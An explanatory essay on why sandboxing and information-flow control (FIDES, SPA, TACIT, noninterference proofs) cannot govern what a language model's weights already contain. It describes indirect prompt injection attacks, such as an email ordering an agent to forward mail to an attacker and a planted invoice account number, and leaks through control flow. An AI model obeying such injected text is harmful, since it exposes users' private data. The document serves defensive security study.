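# Authority and Knowledge: Why Runtime Isolation Cannot Remove What a Model's Weights Contain

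## Two sources of what a model can use: its context and its weights

Runtime isolation means running a program under limits, enforced by other software, on which files it can open and which machines it can contact, if any. Computer scientists developed the main ideas in the 1960s and 1970s, when many people had begun to share one computer. AI companies now apply them to large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, because a model that can send email or run commands can do serious damage when it goes wrong or somebody tricks it. The runtime is the software around the model that hands it text, reads its output and carries out its requests. A sandbox is a closed environment in which the runtime keeps a program, so that the program can use only what the operator put inside.

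A language model computes its output from its context and its weights. The context is the text that the runtime gives the model for the current task. The weights are numbers, usually billions of them, that are set during training and determine how the model responds to any text. The runtime controls what goes into the context but does not change the weights.

A user asks an assistant how much gas five grams of baking soda gives off in plenty of vinegar. The assistant has no internet access, files or record of earlier conversations. It answers that the reaction gives off about 1.4 litres of carbon dioxide, which is correct if we ignore the gas that stays dissolved in the vinegar. A mole of baking soda (the chemist's standard count of molecules) weighs 84 grams and yields one mole of gas, which fills about 24 litres at room temperature, so the volume in litres is about 5 ÷ 84 × 24. The question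 doesn't include the figures 84 and 24, and the assistant has nowhere to look them up.

### How facts get into the weights

They came from pretraining, the long first stage of a model's training. A training program takes a passage from a huge collection of text, gives the model the beginning, and has it assign a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The program compares those probabilities with the actual next token and shifts the weights very slightly to make that token more likely. It repeats this billions or trillions of times. If the passage runs "vinegar and baking soda give off carbon", the next word is "dioxide", and one such adjustment changes almost nothing. After hundreds of pages about the same reaction, the weights give "dioxide" a high probability in all sorts of sentences, even though nobody wrote a rule about vinegar and the fact isn't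 stored as a row in a table.

Researchers know only roughly where the weights store a model's knowledge. *The Future of Facts* (2026) summarizes their findings that factual associations appear to sit in the MLP layers, blocks of arithmetic that recur throughout the model, and that recall improves as models get larger. This storage differs from a database in that further training on "A is B" does not teach a model that B is A.

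The link from training text to recall is easiest to trace in a model whose training text is public. *NanoKnow* (Gu, Jedidi and Lin, 2026) studied nanochat, a family of small models trained on 97 million public web documents. The researchers took questions from two standard test sets, searched the documents for each answer, and had a separate language model check that the passages answered the question. Then they put the questions to nanochat with no supporting text. On questions from Google users, a model with 1.9 billion weights got about 20% exactly right when the search had found the answer in the training text, and 0.8% when it had not. In the larger models, accuracy was more than twice as high for answers that appeared in more than fifty documents as for answers that appeared in one to five.

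The smallest models, with 561 million weights, scored below 1% even on questions whose answers were in their training text. Gu and colleagues suggest that models of that size lack the capacity to memorise. The models may simply have been bad at answering questions, though, since they scored only 2 or 3% on the Google questions even when given the relevant passage. Common facts may also be easier facts. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) offers a more direct comparison, using an extreme form of data filtering (leaving chosen material out of training). A model trained on anonymised text scored 3.8% on a test of factual recall, against 40.3% for a matching model trained on the original text.

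### Why the context is easier to control

Anthropic's 2025 guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines context as the set of tokens that goes into a model when it generates text. These include the operator's instructions, the user's messages, descriptions of the available tools, any documents, and the tools' results so far. The runtime assembles this material each time it calls the model. An engineer can print all of it, search it, delete a paragraph and run the model again. Some runtimes also label the data in the context and track where it flows.

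Once the runtime clears a document from the context, the document has no effect on the next call unless a note or an earlier answer repeats part of it. Anthropic recommends clearing old tool results from long sessions because the model rarely needs to see the raw result again.

No such list exists for the weights. An operator can question the model, but its answers will miss some of what the weights contain. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) describes facts in a model's weights that the model does not reliably produce when it always picks the most probable next token. They appear when researchers add randomness to the choice of token and sample repeatedly. The operator could instead search the training text, if the developer has published it. *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need* (2026) relies on automatic search because nobody can check billions of tokens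 by hand. Its definition of what a model should be able to answer also excludes anything the model might derive by combining several facts, which is what the baking soda question requires.

The developer cannot fill the gap either. Anthropic's engineers do not program Claude directly. Claude learns its own strategies from data, and according to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), those strategies "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers".

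In practice, a model can draw on both sources to answer the same question. When Gu and colleagues gave the 1.9-billion-weight model a passage containing the answer, its accuracy on the Google questions rose from about 20% to 47%. Even with a passage supplied, the models did better on questions whose answers had also been in their training text. An operator therefore cannot tell from a correct answer which source it came from.

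### Authority, capability and confinement

Security engineers call what a sandbox limits "authority". *Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) defines it as the effects a program may cause, either directly with its own permissions or indirectly through other programs that act for it. A program without permission to read the password file still has authority to read it if another program with permission keeps sending it copies. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) applies nearly the same definition to agents, which are models that use tools to carry out a task. An agent's authority covers the resources it may access and the effects it may produce.

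A capability is one way to grant authority. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) describes it as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder may use the object it names. Miller and Shapiro show the advantage with two Unix commands that can each copy a file. The command "cp" receives two file names and must run with all of the user's authority over files, because the user might name any of them. The command "cat" can do the same job with two files that the system has already opened for it, and it needs no other access. AI researchers often use "capability" to mean an ability, something a model is skilled at, which no such ticket can grant or take away.

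Saltzer and Schroeder also gave the classic statement of the principle of least privilege, which is that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. This mainly limits the damage from an accident or error, but it also leaves fewer programs to audit when somebody suspects misuse. Their principle of complete mediation requires a check on every access to every object. In their simplest design, a register holds the lowest memory address a program may use and the number of locations beyond it, and the hardware checks every memory reference against those two numbers.

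In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a different risk, that a customer runs somebody else's program on private data and the program passes the data back to the program's owner. Blocking files and messages is not enough, because the program could encode the data in the bill for its services or in how heavily it loads the machine. Lampson's rules require a confined program to be memoryless, keeping nothing from one call to the next, and any program it calls must be either trusted or confined as well. Miller and Shapiro illustrate successful confinement with a calculator in a box, bought from a manufacturer the buyer does not trust. No wires come out of the box, so the financial data the buyer enters stays inside it.

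All of this is about what a program can reach and where data can go. What the program already contained hardly came up, and it mattered little in the 1970s. The borrowed software that Saltzer and Schroeder had in mind was an interpreter for the programming language APL, or a fast routine for sorting files. Somebody had written it line by line and could inspect it, even if the customer could not. Lampson's program, for example, could be proprietary and have private data of its own. Saltzer and Schroeder treated a thorough audit of every borrowed program as possible but ruinously expensive, and offered confinement as the alternative. A sorting routine also contains nothing about chemistry or salaries, so if it can't read the payroll file, it has no payroll information to use.

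A language model can satisfy the old rules without meeting that expectation. If its weights stay frozen and the runtime discards the context after each call, it is memoryless in Lampson's sense. An operator can seal it as tightly as the calculator, but its weights still contain everything that pretraining put there. Miller and Shapiro's theory accounts for this by classing access to plain data, such as numbers, as "knowledge limited rather than permission limited", meaning that a program that can work out a number, whether it is 3 or somebody's private key, has the number.

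Least privilege has the same problem. Rauba, Seputis and colleagues (2026) observe in *No More, No Less* that a shorter prompt does not remove knowledge from a model, and that AI companies typically serve every user from the same weights. An operator can give the chemist's account access to a database and deny it to the intern's, but both accounts can still get the molar mass, 84 grams per mole, from the model's weights.

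### What the runtime sees when the assistant answers

The assistant in the baking soda example has about as little authority as a useful system can have. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) rates agents on seven dimensions of flexibility, and this assistant is at the bottom of each. Among other limits, it has no external data, memory or tools, and it can only reply in text. These limits leave an attacker a single route, from the user's input to the model's output, but they don't affect the model's recall of a chemical fact.

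| Step | What the runtime can see | What the runtime can block |
|---|---|---|
| The user sends the question | The full text | The question, before it reaches the model |
| The runtime assembles the context | Every word | Any part of it |
| The model requests a file, tool or connection | Every request (here there are none) | Every request |
| The weights supply "84 grams per mole" | Arithmetic, with no fact marked in it | Nothing, short of not running the model |
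| The model produces its answer | The full text | Some or all of it, before the user reads it |

Complete mediation has no separate access to check in the fourth row. Opening a file is a distinct event, and a guard can check the file's name against a list. But a model must be able to read all its weights to run, and it draws on the same weights for a question about vinegar as for one about Shakespeare. Even if the runtime recorded every multiplication, it would have no index of which ones amounted to recalling a molar mass.

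The recalled fact need not appear in the answer, either. *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps* describes how Anthropic researchers traced the internal computation of Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older model. To complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model internally worked out Texas first, then used it to reach Austin. "Texas" was in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers could also change such steps. When they replaced the internal values representing "antonym" with those for "synonym", the model completed "the opposite of small is" with "little". Researchers can therefore observe and change some of what happens inside a model, but this was laboratory work on selected prompts, and an ordinary runtime can't do anything like it.

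### Technical and strategic knowledge

The baking soda sum is technical knowledge, which is knowing how to make or do something specific. Strategic knowledge is knowing how people and institutions behave, including the people who oversee the system, and it helps a model choose among actions. A harmless example is knowing that a busy reviewer will read a document's summary closely and skim the appendices. Technical knowledge is of little use to a user until some of it reaches the output, where a filter might catch it. Strategic knowledge can affect what a model puts in the summary even if the model never writes anything about reviewers.

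Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant argued in their 2019 essay *Thoughts on Human Models* that this second kind deserves separate caution. They imagine an advanced AI that designs a city's transit system. Its makers run it in a sandbox on made-up city data, and people inspect the designs. If the system only knows about transit, a design that looks good is fair evidence that it is good. If the system also has a detailed model of what people approve of, a design that looks good is weaker evidence, because its appeal may come from that model. This is true even if the sandbox is perfect, because the value of the test depends on what the system had learned before it was put there.

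This argument concerns a hypothetical system and has no experiment behind it, and Kumar and Garrabrant did not think it decisive. They conceded that a system with no model of people would be hard to put to good use, and that even abstract puzzles contain some information about their designers. They also thought an AI was much more likely to form a model of people if it learned from human text and video than if it learned in an artificial world. Today's language models learn from human text, which supplies both kinds of knowledge at once.

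A well-built runtime can guarantee that the sealed assistant contacted nobody and opened no file, but not that it avoided using what its weights contain about chemistry or the person asking.

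## What information-flow control enforces around a language model

If an assistant can read and send email, an attacker can email the user a message containing orders for the assistant, such as to forward the newest email in the inbox to an outside address. The runtime puts that message into the context next to the user's request, and the model may obey it. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. Developers can train a model to resist such orders or use a filter to detect them, but neither method works every time.

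In information-flow control, the runtime labels data by sensitivity or trustworthiness and blocks actions that would send it where its label forbids. This doesn't depend on anyone detecting the attack. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system of this kind built at Microsoft. FIDES relies on the fact that a model can't send an email by itself. The model outputs text that names a tool and its arguments, and the runtime either runs the tool or blocks the call.

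### Labels and how they combine

A FIDES label has two parts. The integrity part is "trusted" or "untrusted", depending on whether an outsider could have tampered with the data. The confidentiality part records who may read it. The simplest version has only "public" and "secret", and a finer version lists the permitted readers. For an email, Costa and colleagues count the sender and recipients as the permitted readers.

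When the runtime combines two pieces of data, the result needs a label too. The labels form a lattice, which is an ordering from less to more restrictive in which any two labels have a join: the least restrictive label that is at least as strict as both. Joining "trusted" with "untrusted" gives "untrusted". Joining two lists of readers keeps only the people on both. If Ann, Ben and Carla may read one document and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, then only Ben and Carla may read a text based on both. With ⊔ for the join and R₁ and R₂ for the two lists of readers:

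(trusted, R₁) ⊔ (untrusted, R₂) = (untrusted, R₁ ∩ R₂)

In an ordinary program, taint tracking can follow a value from one line of code to the next. It can't do this inside a language model, because any word in the context may have affected any word of the reply. FIDES therefore gives the reply the join of the labels of everything in the context. A single untrusted email in the context makes the whole reply untrusted, even if the email had no effect on it. A tool's result gets the join of the labels on the call, the arguments and any stored data the tool read.

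The runtime checks these labels against a policy before each tool call. Costa and colleagues start from two rules. The first allows a consequential call, such as a payment, only if its label is trusted. The second allows a call to send data only if every recipient is a permitted reader. The second rule limits where the data can end up, but it does not stop an injected instruction from steering the agent.

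For sending email, satisfying either rule is enough: the call goes ahead if every recipient may read the contents or if the model requested it from a trusted context. Users can therefore choose to share their own private data, but a stranger's email cannot cause the model to send that data to people who aren't allowed to read it.

### One task, with the label at each step

Costa and colleagues illustrate the danger with a user who asks an agent to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to a manager. We will call the user Maya and her manager Ruth, and assume that the request includes Ruth's address. Maya's inbox contains a progress report from her colleague Tom and an email in which an attacker mentions the project and tells the agent to send the attacker the top email in the mailbox.

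A runtime that tracks labels and does nothing else would handle the task like this:

| Step | Integrity | Permitted readers | Policy check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya's request enters the context | Trusted | Everyone | None needed |
| The model asks for emails about the project | Trusted | Everyone | Allowed |
| Tom's report enters the context | Untrusted | Maya, Tom | None needed |
| The attacker's email enters the context | Untrusted | Maya, the attacker | None needed |
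| The model asks to send the top email to the attacker | Untrusted | Maya | Refused |
| The model asks to send the summary to Ruth | Untrusted | Maya | Refused |

By the fifth row, the context contains both emails, and Maya is the only person on both lists of readers. The attacker is not a permitted reader, and the request came from an untrusted context. The call therefore fails both halves of the email rule, no matter how persuasive the attacker's message is.

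The call Maya wanted also fails, for the same two reasons. The label on a context can only get stricter as material comes in, so once this agent has read the inbox, it can do very little for the rest of the session.

### Hiding tool results from the planning model

FIDES avoids this by keeping untrusted text out of the context. When a tool returns something with a stricter label than the context has, the runtime stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass that name to another tool, and the runtime substitutes the stored text just before the tool runs. FIDES hides only what it must, so the model can still see an email's trusted date when a variable name replaces the untrusted body.

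A model still has to read the emails to summarise them. FIDES gives that job to a second, quarantined model, an idea that the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. The planning model supplies an instruction and the names of some variables. The quarantined model reads the contents of those variables but has no tools, and the runtime puts its answer into a new variable with the appropriate join of labels.

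| Step | What the planning model sees | Label on the new data | Policy check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya's request arrives | The full text | Trusted; everyone | None needed |
| The runtime fetches the emails | Variable names | Untrusted; each email's own readers | Allowed |
| The quarantined model writes a summary | Another variable name | Untrusted; Maya only | Allowed |
| The planning model asks to send that variable to Ruth | Its own request | Call: trusted. Contents: untrusted; Maya only | Allowed |

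Ruth still isn't permitted to read the contents. But the planning model has received only Maya's request and some names, so its call is trusted, and the email rule lets trusted calls share private data. The attacker's instruction reaches only the quarantined model, which can't send anything.

The attacker can still spoil the summary. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email that makes the quarantined model return an empty summary. A stricter policy could require the message itself to be trusted, but then the system could not send any summary of outside email.

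If the planning model inspects a variable's contents, its context takes on the variable's label and the restrictions in the first table apply again. Some tasks seem to require this, such as creating a calendar event only if somebody has asked for a meeting. For such cases, FIDES can force the quarantined model to answer yes or no, which leaves almost no room for a hidden instruction, and a policy can let the planning model act on the answer. But Zhou and Zhang point out that a single "yes" when asked whether a draft is approved for release can be enough to make the agent send confidential data outside the company.

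### What explicit secrecy promises

Costa and colleagues prove that this kind of tracking can enforce a property called explicit secrecy. Let d₁ and d₂ be two possible states of all the data that the tools store, and write d₁ =ₗ d₂ if they agree on everything public, whatever secrets they contain. Take the steps that the agent carries out when it starts from d₁, and let g be the combined effect of those steps on the stored data. The agent satisfies explicit secrecy if

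g(d₁) =ₗ g(d₂) for every d₂ such that d₁ =ₗ d₂.

If we run the same steps with different secrets, everything public comes out the same. This rules out direct flows, in which a step moves secret data into a public place.

The definition compares the same steps in both worlds, so it does not cover what an observer might learn from the agent's choice of steps. Suppose an agent reads a confidential file about a merger, then publishes the cafeteria menu only if the merger is going ahead. The menu contains no secrets, and the publishing tool takes no arguments from the model. Publishing has the same effect on the public data in both worlds, so explicit secrecy holds, but anyone who knows the arrangement can tell from the menu's publication that the merger is going ahead. The definition also does not cover leaks through timing or the length of network packets.

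Costa and colleagues accepted this gap deliberately. Noninterference, the stronger property that would close it, would in practice forbid almost any publicly visible action after the agent had read a secret. Web browsers and earlier systems that track information flow on smartphones make the same compromise. It is sensible for the attack in Maya's inbox, where the attacker wants the text of an email and would learn little from the order of tool calls.

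### The 2025 results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo is a test suite with 97 user tasks in four simulated settings: an office workspace, a travel service, a bank and the chat program Slack. It also supplies attackers' goals and injects instructions into the data that the agent reads. Costa and colleagues tested agents running OpenAI's GPT-4o against its "tool knowledge" attack, in which the attacker knows what tools the agent has.

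An ordinary agent carried out 152 of the injected instructions. FIDES carried out none with its policy checks on. With the checks off, it carried out 21, because it sometimes opened a variable and followed the instructions inside. The best defence without guarantees, which has the model discard unneeded tools at the start, let through 20.

AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted three successful attacks against the full system, but Costa and colleagues discounted them after reading the logs. Across all the agents they tested, some of the discounted successes were calls that the runtime had refused. Others were harmless actions that the policy allows, such as creating a calendar event with no guests. In a third group, the attack only changed the agent's wording, for instance by making it tell the user to visit a certain hotel. FIDES marks such text as untrusted but does not stop it. The final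 count of zero therefore covers only injections that broke the policies, not every injection that had an effect.

The labels were also unusually good, because Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any of AgentDojo's attacks used it. This gives a clean test of the mechanism, but a company installing FIDES would have to work out which data an outsider could have written. Zhou and Zhang note that the system depends on trusted code around each tool to assign the labels. If that code marks a poisoned document as trusted, the policy check will let the attack through even when the check itself works correctly.

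This protection greatly reduced the share of tasks completed. With GPT-4o, the unprotected agent completed 84% of tasks, averaged over the four settings, and FIDES with policies completed 50%. With OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before answering, the figures were 84% and 61%. Costa and colleagues instead emphasise that FIDES beats simple label tracking with the same policies by 8 percentage points with GPT-4o and 16 with o1, which shows the value of hiding results in variables. For a company deciding whether to adopt the system, the loss of 34 or 23 points against an unprotected agent matters more.

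Some of that loss was intentional. Many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, for example to schedule a payment. The policy is meant to stop untrusted files from controlling bank actions, and no policy of this kind can distinguish a genuine bill from a forged one. Other failures occurred because GPT-4o confused variable names or made unnecessary calls. The improvement with o1 suggests that stronger models lose less, and both models are now far behind the best.

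A few tasks succeeded because the model guessed. In one, the user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The agent could see amounts and dates but not the hidden descriptions. It decided that a large payment looked suspicious and changed the password. The runtime allowed this because nothing untrusted had entered the context. A stricter version of the system, which could not look inside variables at all, sometimes picked the right highly rated hotel without seeing any ratings or reviews. The labels were correct in both cases because they record what the model had been shown, and a guess adds nothing to the context.

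### Putting labels on decisions

*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026), published in August, extends the labels to the agent's choices. The planning model runs once for each request, before any tool runs, and writes a complete plan in a small language. The language has six kinds of step: retrieving a stored result, calling a tool, consulting a quarantined model, showing something to the user, branching and looping.

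A checker then computes a label for every value in the plan, even though most of the values don't exist yet. It can do this because whoever deploys the agent has already set how secret and how trustworthy to consider each tool's output. Text that the planning model writes into the plan itself, such as a number or a name, gets the same label as the user's request.

When a step lies inside a branch, the checker joins the label of the branch's condition to the label of the step. In the cafeteria menu example, publishing the menu depends on the merger file, so the publishing step would inherit the file's secrecy and the checker would reject the plan before the agent opened anything. A rejected plan ends the request. SPA does not let the model revise the plan, because an attacker might use the checker's feedback to find a version that passes.

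SPA also handles attacks that take effect after a delay. Girrens and Wang describe an agent that fetches an invoice on Monday containing an account number planted by an attacker. On Tuesday, the user asks the agent to pay Monday's invoice. The attack does not need an injected instruction, because the agent pays the wrong person by doing what the user asked. SPA stores the invoice with its label and shows Tuesday's planning model only a description of it. The plan can retrieve the account number, but the number is still untrusted, so a payment tool that requires trusted input will not accept it.

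On AgentDojo, with the small model GPT-5.4-nano, SPA stopped all 949 attacks. On a version of the suite that spreads each task over several requests, 0.2% of attacks succeeded, including two in runs that SPA had rejected. Label checking reduced completed tasks from 53.0% to 29.0% on the original suite. It rejected about half of all runs, usually because a plan passed the output of an untrusted tool to a tool that required more trusted input.

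Most of the protection on this test came from planning first. With label checking off, only four of the 949 attacks succeeded. Label checking stopped those four but reduced task completion by 24 percentage points. That trade looks very poor on AgentDojo, which mainly tests injected orders and, according to Girrens and Wang, barely tests dormant attacks. Labels matter most against attacks like the planted account number, and nobody has yet measured how often SPA would encounter them.

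According to Zhou and Zhang's survey of November 2026, other developers are working on what an agent should do after a refusal. A system called Prudentia accounts for the policies when it plans, so fewer calls need special approval. APPA lets work continue in an isolated branch under rules for recovery.

### Finding out what influenced an action

FIDES and SPA both treat an untrusted source as an influence whether or not it made any difference. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, April 2026) describes NeuroTaint, a tool that reads the log of a finished run and tries to establish which source affected which action. It does not block any actions.

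For each sensitive call, NeuroTaint first checks whether the arguments contain content from the source. It searches for a unique marker that it planted in the source when the agent fetched it, then for overlapping strings. If neither search finds a match, it compares meanings, which can catch a paraphrase. It repeats this comparison with small chunks in case the relevant passage is a small part of a long page.

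An injected instruction can change what an agent does even when none of its text appears in the resulting call. Cai and colleagues describe a search result containing an instruction to send the agent's findings to an outside server before running any code. The agent sends its own research notes, which contain none of the search result's text. When NeuroTaint finds no matching content, it uses a language model to judge whether the agent would still have made the call if the source had contained something neutral. It also saves labels with anything the agent writes to long-term memory, so it can connect a report to a document the agent read days earlier.

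Cai and colleagues wrote 400 test scenarios across 20 agent frameworks, half of which contained a real flow from an untrusted source to a sensitive action. NeuroTaint found 187 of the 200 real flows and raised 16 false alarms. Its F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms into one number where 1 is perfect, was 0.928, compared with 0.522 for a baseline modelled on FIDES.

I would not read this as a defeat for FIDES, whose job is to block a dangerous call before it happens.

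Most of the baseline's 106 false alarms came from treating every path from an untrusted source as suspect, which is reasonable for a system built for blocking. The baseline flagged nothing on four of the 20 frameworks, and those four account for 40 of its 92 misses. This may reflect how Cai and colleagues set it up more than any weakness in labels. The systems scored almost the same on two older test suites.

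Fourteen of NeuroTaint's 16 false alarms came from scenarios where the agent's output only shared a topic with the source, and NeuroTaint got every scenario of that type wrong. Six other scenarios tested outputs that the model could have produced from its weights alone. NeuroTaint correctly cleared five of them, and the baseline cleared three. Six cases are too few to show how well an auditor can separate information in a model's input from information already in its weights.

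### When the model itself may be hostile

FIDES treats the model as trusted and guards against the text it reads. TACIT, the system presented in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), instead treats the cloud-hosted model as a possible attacker that cooperates fully with whoever wants the data.

Under TACIT, the model acts by submitting short Scala programs, and a compiler checks each program before it runs. A program needs a capability, an unforgeable access token, to open a folder or contact a server. The compiler records in each value's type which capabilities that value can use, so it can identify "pure" functions, which hold no capabilities and can compute an answer but can't write a file or send a message.

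The program receives secret files inside a wrapper called Classified. It may apply a pure function to the contents, and the result stays in the wrapper. If the function tries to copy the secret into an ordinary file, the compiler rejects the program because the function's type shows that it uses a file capability. When the program prints a wrapped value, the user sees the text on a separate channel and the model receives only asterisks.

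Odersky and colleagues describe an agent that must compare confidential contracts and summarise the changes. The cloud model writes a program that fetches the contracts, finds the differences, passes them to a separate model for summarising and saves the result. The cloud model never sees the contracts' text. The separate model does, so the operator has to trust it, but it has no tools and its answer stays wrapped.

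An ordinary sandbox could not protect the contracts in this case because the agent has permission both to read them and to talk to the cloud model, so it could read them and then send their contents to that model. TACIT blocks that flow even if the model tries to cause it. But a program could still reveal one bit by running longer when a contract contains a certain clause, and the compiler can't check what outside commands do if the operator allows the agent to run them.

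To test the system, Odersky and colleagues gave agents a software project with a folder of secrets, including passwords and confidential documents. They paired each of 12 legitimate tasks with 10 injection attacks, and added 11 requests in which the user directly asked for secrets or posed as someone entitled to them. With the wrapper on, neither Claude Sonnet 4.6 nor MiniMax M2.5 leaked anything in 131 trials each. With it off, Claude leaked secrets in two trials and MiniMax did in 11, eight of which were direct requests.

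The protection did little harm to performance on these tasks. With the wrapper on, Claude completed 99.2% of the legitimate trials and MiniMax 90.0%, both better than without it. Claude scored lower without the wrapper partly because it ran out of time or stopped to warn the user about an attack. In simulated customer service, three models scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher when they wrote checked programs than when they called tools in the usual way. On a test of repairing real software, MiniMax did slightly worse, at 41.7% compared with 43.3%.

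Odersky and colleagues also ran AgentDojo's own tasks with two other models, and AgentDojo scored one of the 1,926 attacks as a success. In that attack, the user asked the agent to book a particular hotel, and the attacker had planted a recommendation for a different one in the hotel reviews. The agent booked the right hotel, then quoted the reviews to the user, including the planted recommendation.

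## Why the formal guarantee does not cover the weights

The FIDES agent broke no rule when it changed a password based on a guess, because FIDES tracks only what the model has read. The mathematical proofs behind such systems also do not cover the weights, because they compare two runs of a system with identical weights.

### Comparing two runs

Noninterference, which Goguen and Meseguer defined in 1982, is the property that changing protected data never changes what an unauthorised observer sees. Write F(q, s) for what the observer sees when the system receives a public input q and a secret input s. The system satisfies noninterference if

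F(q, s) = F(q, s′) for every q, s and s′.

We run the system twice with the same public input and different secrets, then compare what an outsider sees. If the results ever differ, the outsider can learn something about the secret; otherwise, the output contains no information about it.

This comparison catches leaks that labels can miss. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes one in CaMeL, another system that labels an agent's data. An attacker wants to know whether an account balance is above some threshold. The attacker's code sets a public variable called "rich" to true, changes it to false if the balance is low, and sends an email if it is still true. CaMeL makes a variable secret only when it runs an assignment that depends on a secret. With a high balance, that assignment never runs, so "rich" stays public and CaMeL allows the email. With a low balance, the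 code sends no email, so the two runs differ and noninterference fails.

A language model's output is partly random, so two runs with the same secret can produce different replies. For such systems, the definition compares the probability of each output instead of the outputs themselves.

### A door code in the weights

Suppose a company trains its assistant on old staff memos, many of which give the side door code as 4417. The code has never changed, and the security office now keeps it in a secret file that the assistant can open. A visitor asks the assistant for the code. To test noninterference, we keep the visitor's question the same and change the number in the file.

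| What the assistant does | Reply if the file contains 4417 | Reply if the file contains 9052 | Noninterference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads out the file | 4417 | 9052 | Violated |
| Recites the code from its weights | 4417 | 4417 | Satisfied |
| Declines to answer | No code | No code | Satisfied |

The test is whether the assistant's reply depends on the file. The assistant in the second row passes because it would have answered 4417 even if the file had been empty, but the visitor still walks in through the side door.

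We can see the reason in the formula by writing the weights, θ, explicitly:

F_θ(q, s) = F_θ(q, s′) for every q, s and s′.

The comparison uses the same weights θ in both runs and varies only the secret input, so it cannot detect anything that θ contributes equally to both.

Security theory has long treated constants this way. Lecture slides by Stephen Chong of Harvard give the usual rules for labelling a program. The number 42 is labelled "Low", meaning public, and a variable gets whatever label somebody declared for it. This is sensible for ordinary software, because a 42 in the code would be there whatever a user's private data was, and so reveals nothing about that data. The rule would also label a real password "Low" if a careless programmer had typed it into the code. Somebody could find that mistake by reading the code, but nobody can find door codes by reading through a model's weights.

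Garby and colleagues' theorem has the same limit, although it is far more general than earlier results for agents. It covers every program in a small language for writing agents, including agents that generate and run code, and the proof assistant Lean has checked it. The one exception is that a secret may affect whether a program finishes, and they bound how much this can reveal. If an agent fails to finish in 2% of runs with one secret and 4% with another, the probabilities of what an observer sees can differ by at most the average of those two rates, 3 percentage points.

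The definition treats the language model as a function M, which gives the probability of each possible reply to a conversation. The theorem compares two starting points that look the same to the observer and uses the same M for both. It holds for any M, including one that has memorised every door code in the building.

In this language, a reply gets the label of the conversation that produced it, and anything without a label counts as trustworthy and public. An agent can therefore clear its conversation, ask for the door code, and receive a reply that counts as public.

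### What "trusted and public" implies

FIDES makes the assumption openly. Costa and colleagues treat the user's messages and the agent's configuration, including the language model, as "trusted and public". Write ⊥ for that label, which is the least restrictive one in the lattice, and ℓ for the combined label of everything in the context. If FIDES gave the model a label and joined it to the rest, the reply would get

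ℓ ⊔ ⊥ = ℓ.

The model's label makes no difference, so their algorithm leaves it out.

Explicit secrecy, the weaker property that FIDES guarantees, does not cover the weights either, because the two states compared in its definition contain only the data that the tools store. In their proof, Costa and colleagues also assume that the model is a fixed function that always gives the same reply to the same input.

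"Trusted" can mean that the model will behave well or that what it knows is reliable, and a system can drop the first assumption without changing the second. *APPA* (2026) drops the first by assuming that the model may propose any tool call, whether because of an injected instruction, a hallucination or bad reasoning. Its policy checks are meant to hold regardless. This assumption is more cautious than FIDES's, but APPA's labels describe data that passes through the system, so what the model remembers remains unlabeled even though the system doesn't trust the model's decisions.

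### Which label should the weights get?

The simplest label for the weights is "public", as in FIDES. This may be correct. If a developer trained a model only on documents that anyone may read, the weights need no stricter confidentiality label than the documents. But the system then never tracks information contained in the weights, so if the training text did include private material, the runtime will treat that material as public.

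A correct "public" label may also fail to prevent unwanted disclosure. For example, a published method for making an explosive is correctly labeled public, so the label allows everyone to read it, even if an operator doesn't want an assistant to explain it to customers.

The opposite choice is to label the weights "secret". Wutschitz, Köpf and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Privacy in Machine Learning Pipelines from an Information Flow Control Perspective*, work out what this means for a model that a company has trained further on all its private documents. Such models can repeat training text nearly word for word, so the only people who can safely use one are those with access to every document in the set. There may be no such people. If Ann and Ben may read one document, Ben and Carla a second, and Ann and Carla a third, then

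{Ann, Ben} ∩ {Ben, Carla} ∩ {Ann, Carla} = ∅,

and nobody may see anything the model writes. An agent built on this model could not send a single email under FIDES's confidentiality rule, since no recipient would be a permitted reader.

A company that opens such a model to all its staff is therefore declassifying the documents, which means deliberately letting more people read them. Differential privacy is one way to limit the damage. It adds noise during training so that no single person's data can change the result very much. The parameter ε sets the limit. Apart from a small extra allowance, changing one person's data can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε. Wutschitz and colleagues report that values of ε up to 10 have protected against known attacks in practice, though ε = 10 allows a factor of about 22,000. Noninterference corresponds to ε = 0 with no extra allowance,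 which a developer can achieve only by ignoring the private data. The protection also weakens when many people's documents repeat the same information, as they do in any company where people work together.

That leaves labeling each part of the weights according to the data it came from. An ordinary model has no such parts, because training adjusts the same weights for one document after another. Training a separate model for each combination of permissions would work, but 50 groups of documents have 2⁵⁰ combinations, more than a quadrillion. The remaining option is a model designed to have such parts, for example a separate module for each group.

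### Comparing two training sets

Tiwari, Gururangan and colleagues (2023), in *Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture*, define what such a model should guarantee. They divide the training set D into groups d₁ to dₘ. A user's access policy, a, lists the groups that the user may draw on. Two training sets D and D′ are equivalent for this user, written D =ₐ D′, if they agree on every group in the list. Let M_D(a, x) be the probabilities of all possible outputs when a model trained on D answers the request x under policy a. The model satisfies noninterference for this policy if

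M_D(a, x) = M_D′(a, x) for every x and all D, D′ such that D =ₐ D′.

If we train the system twice, changing only documents that the user may not see, and ask both versions the same question, each possible answer should have the same probability in both versions.

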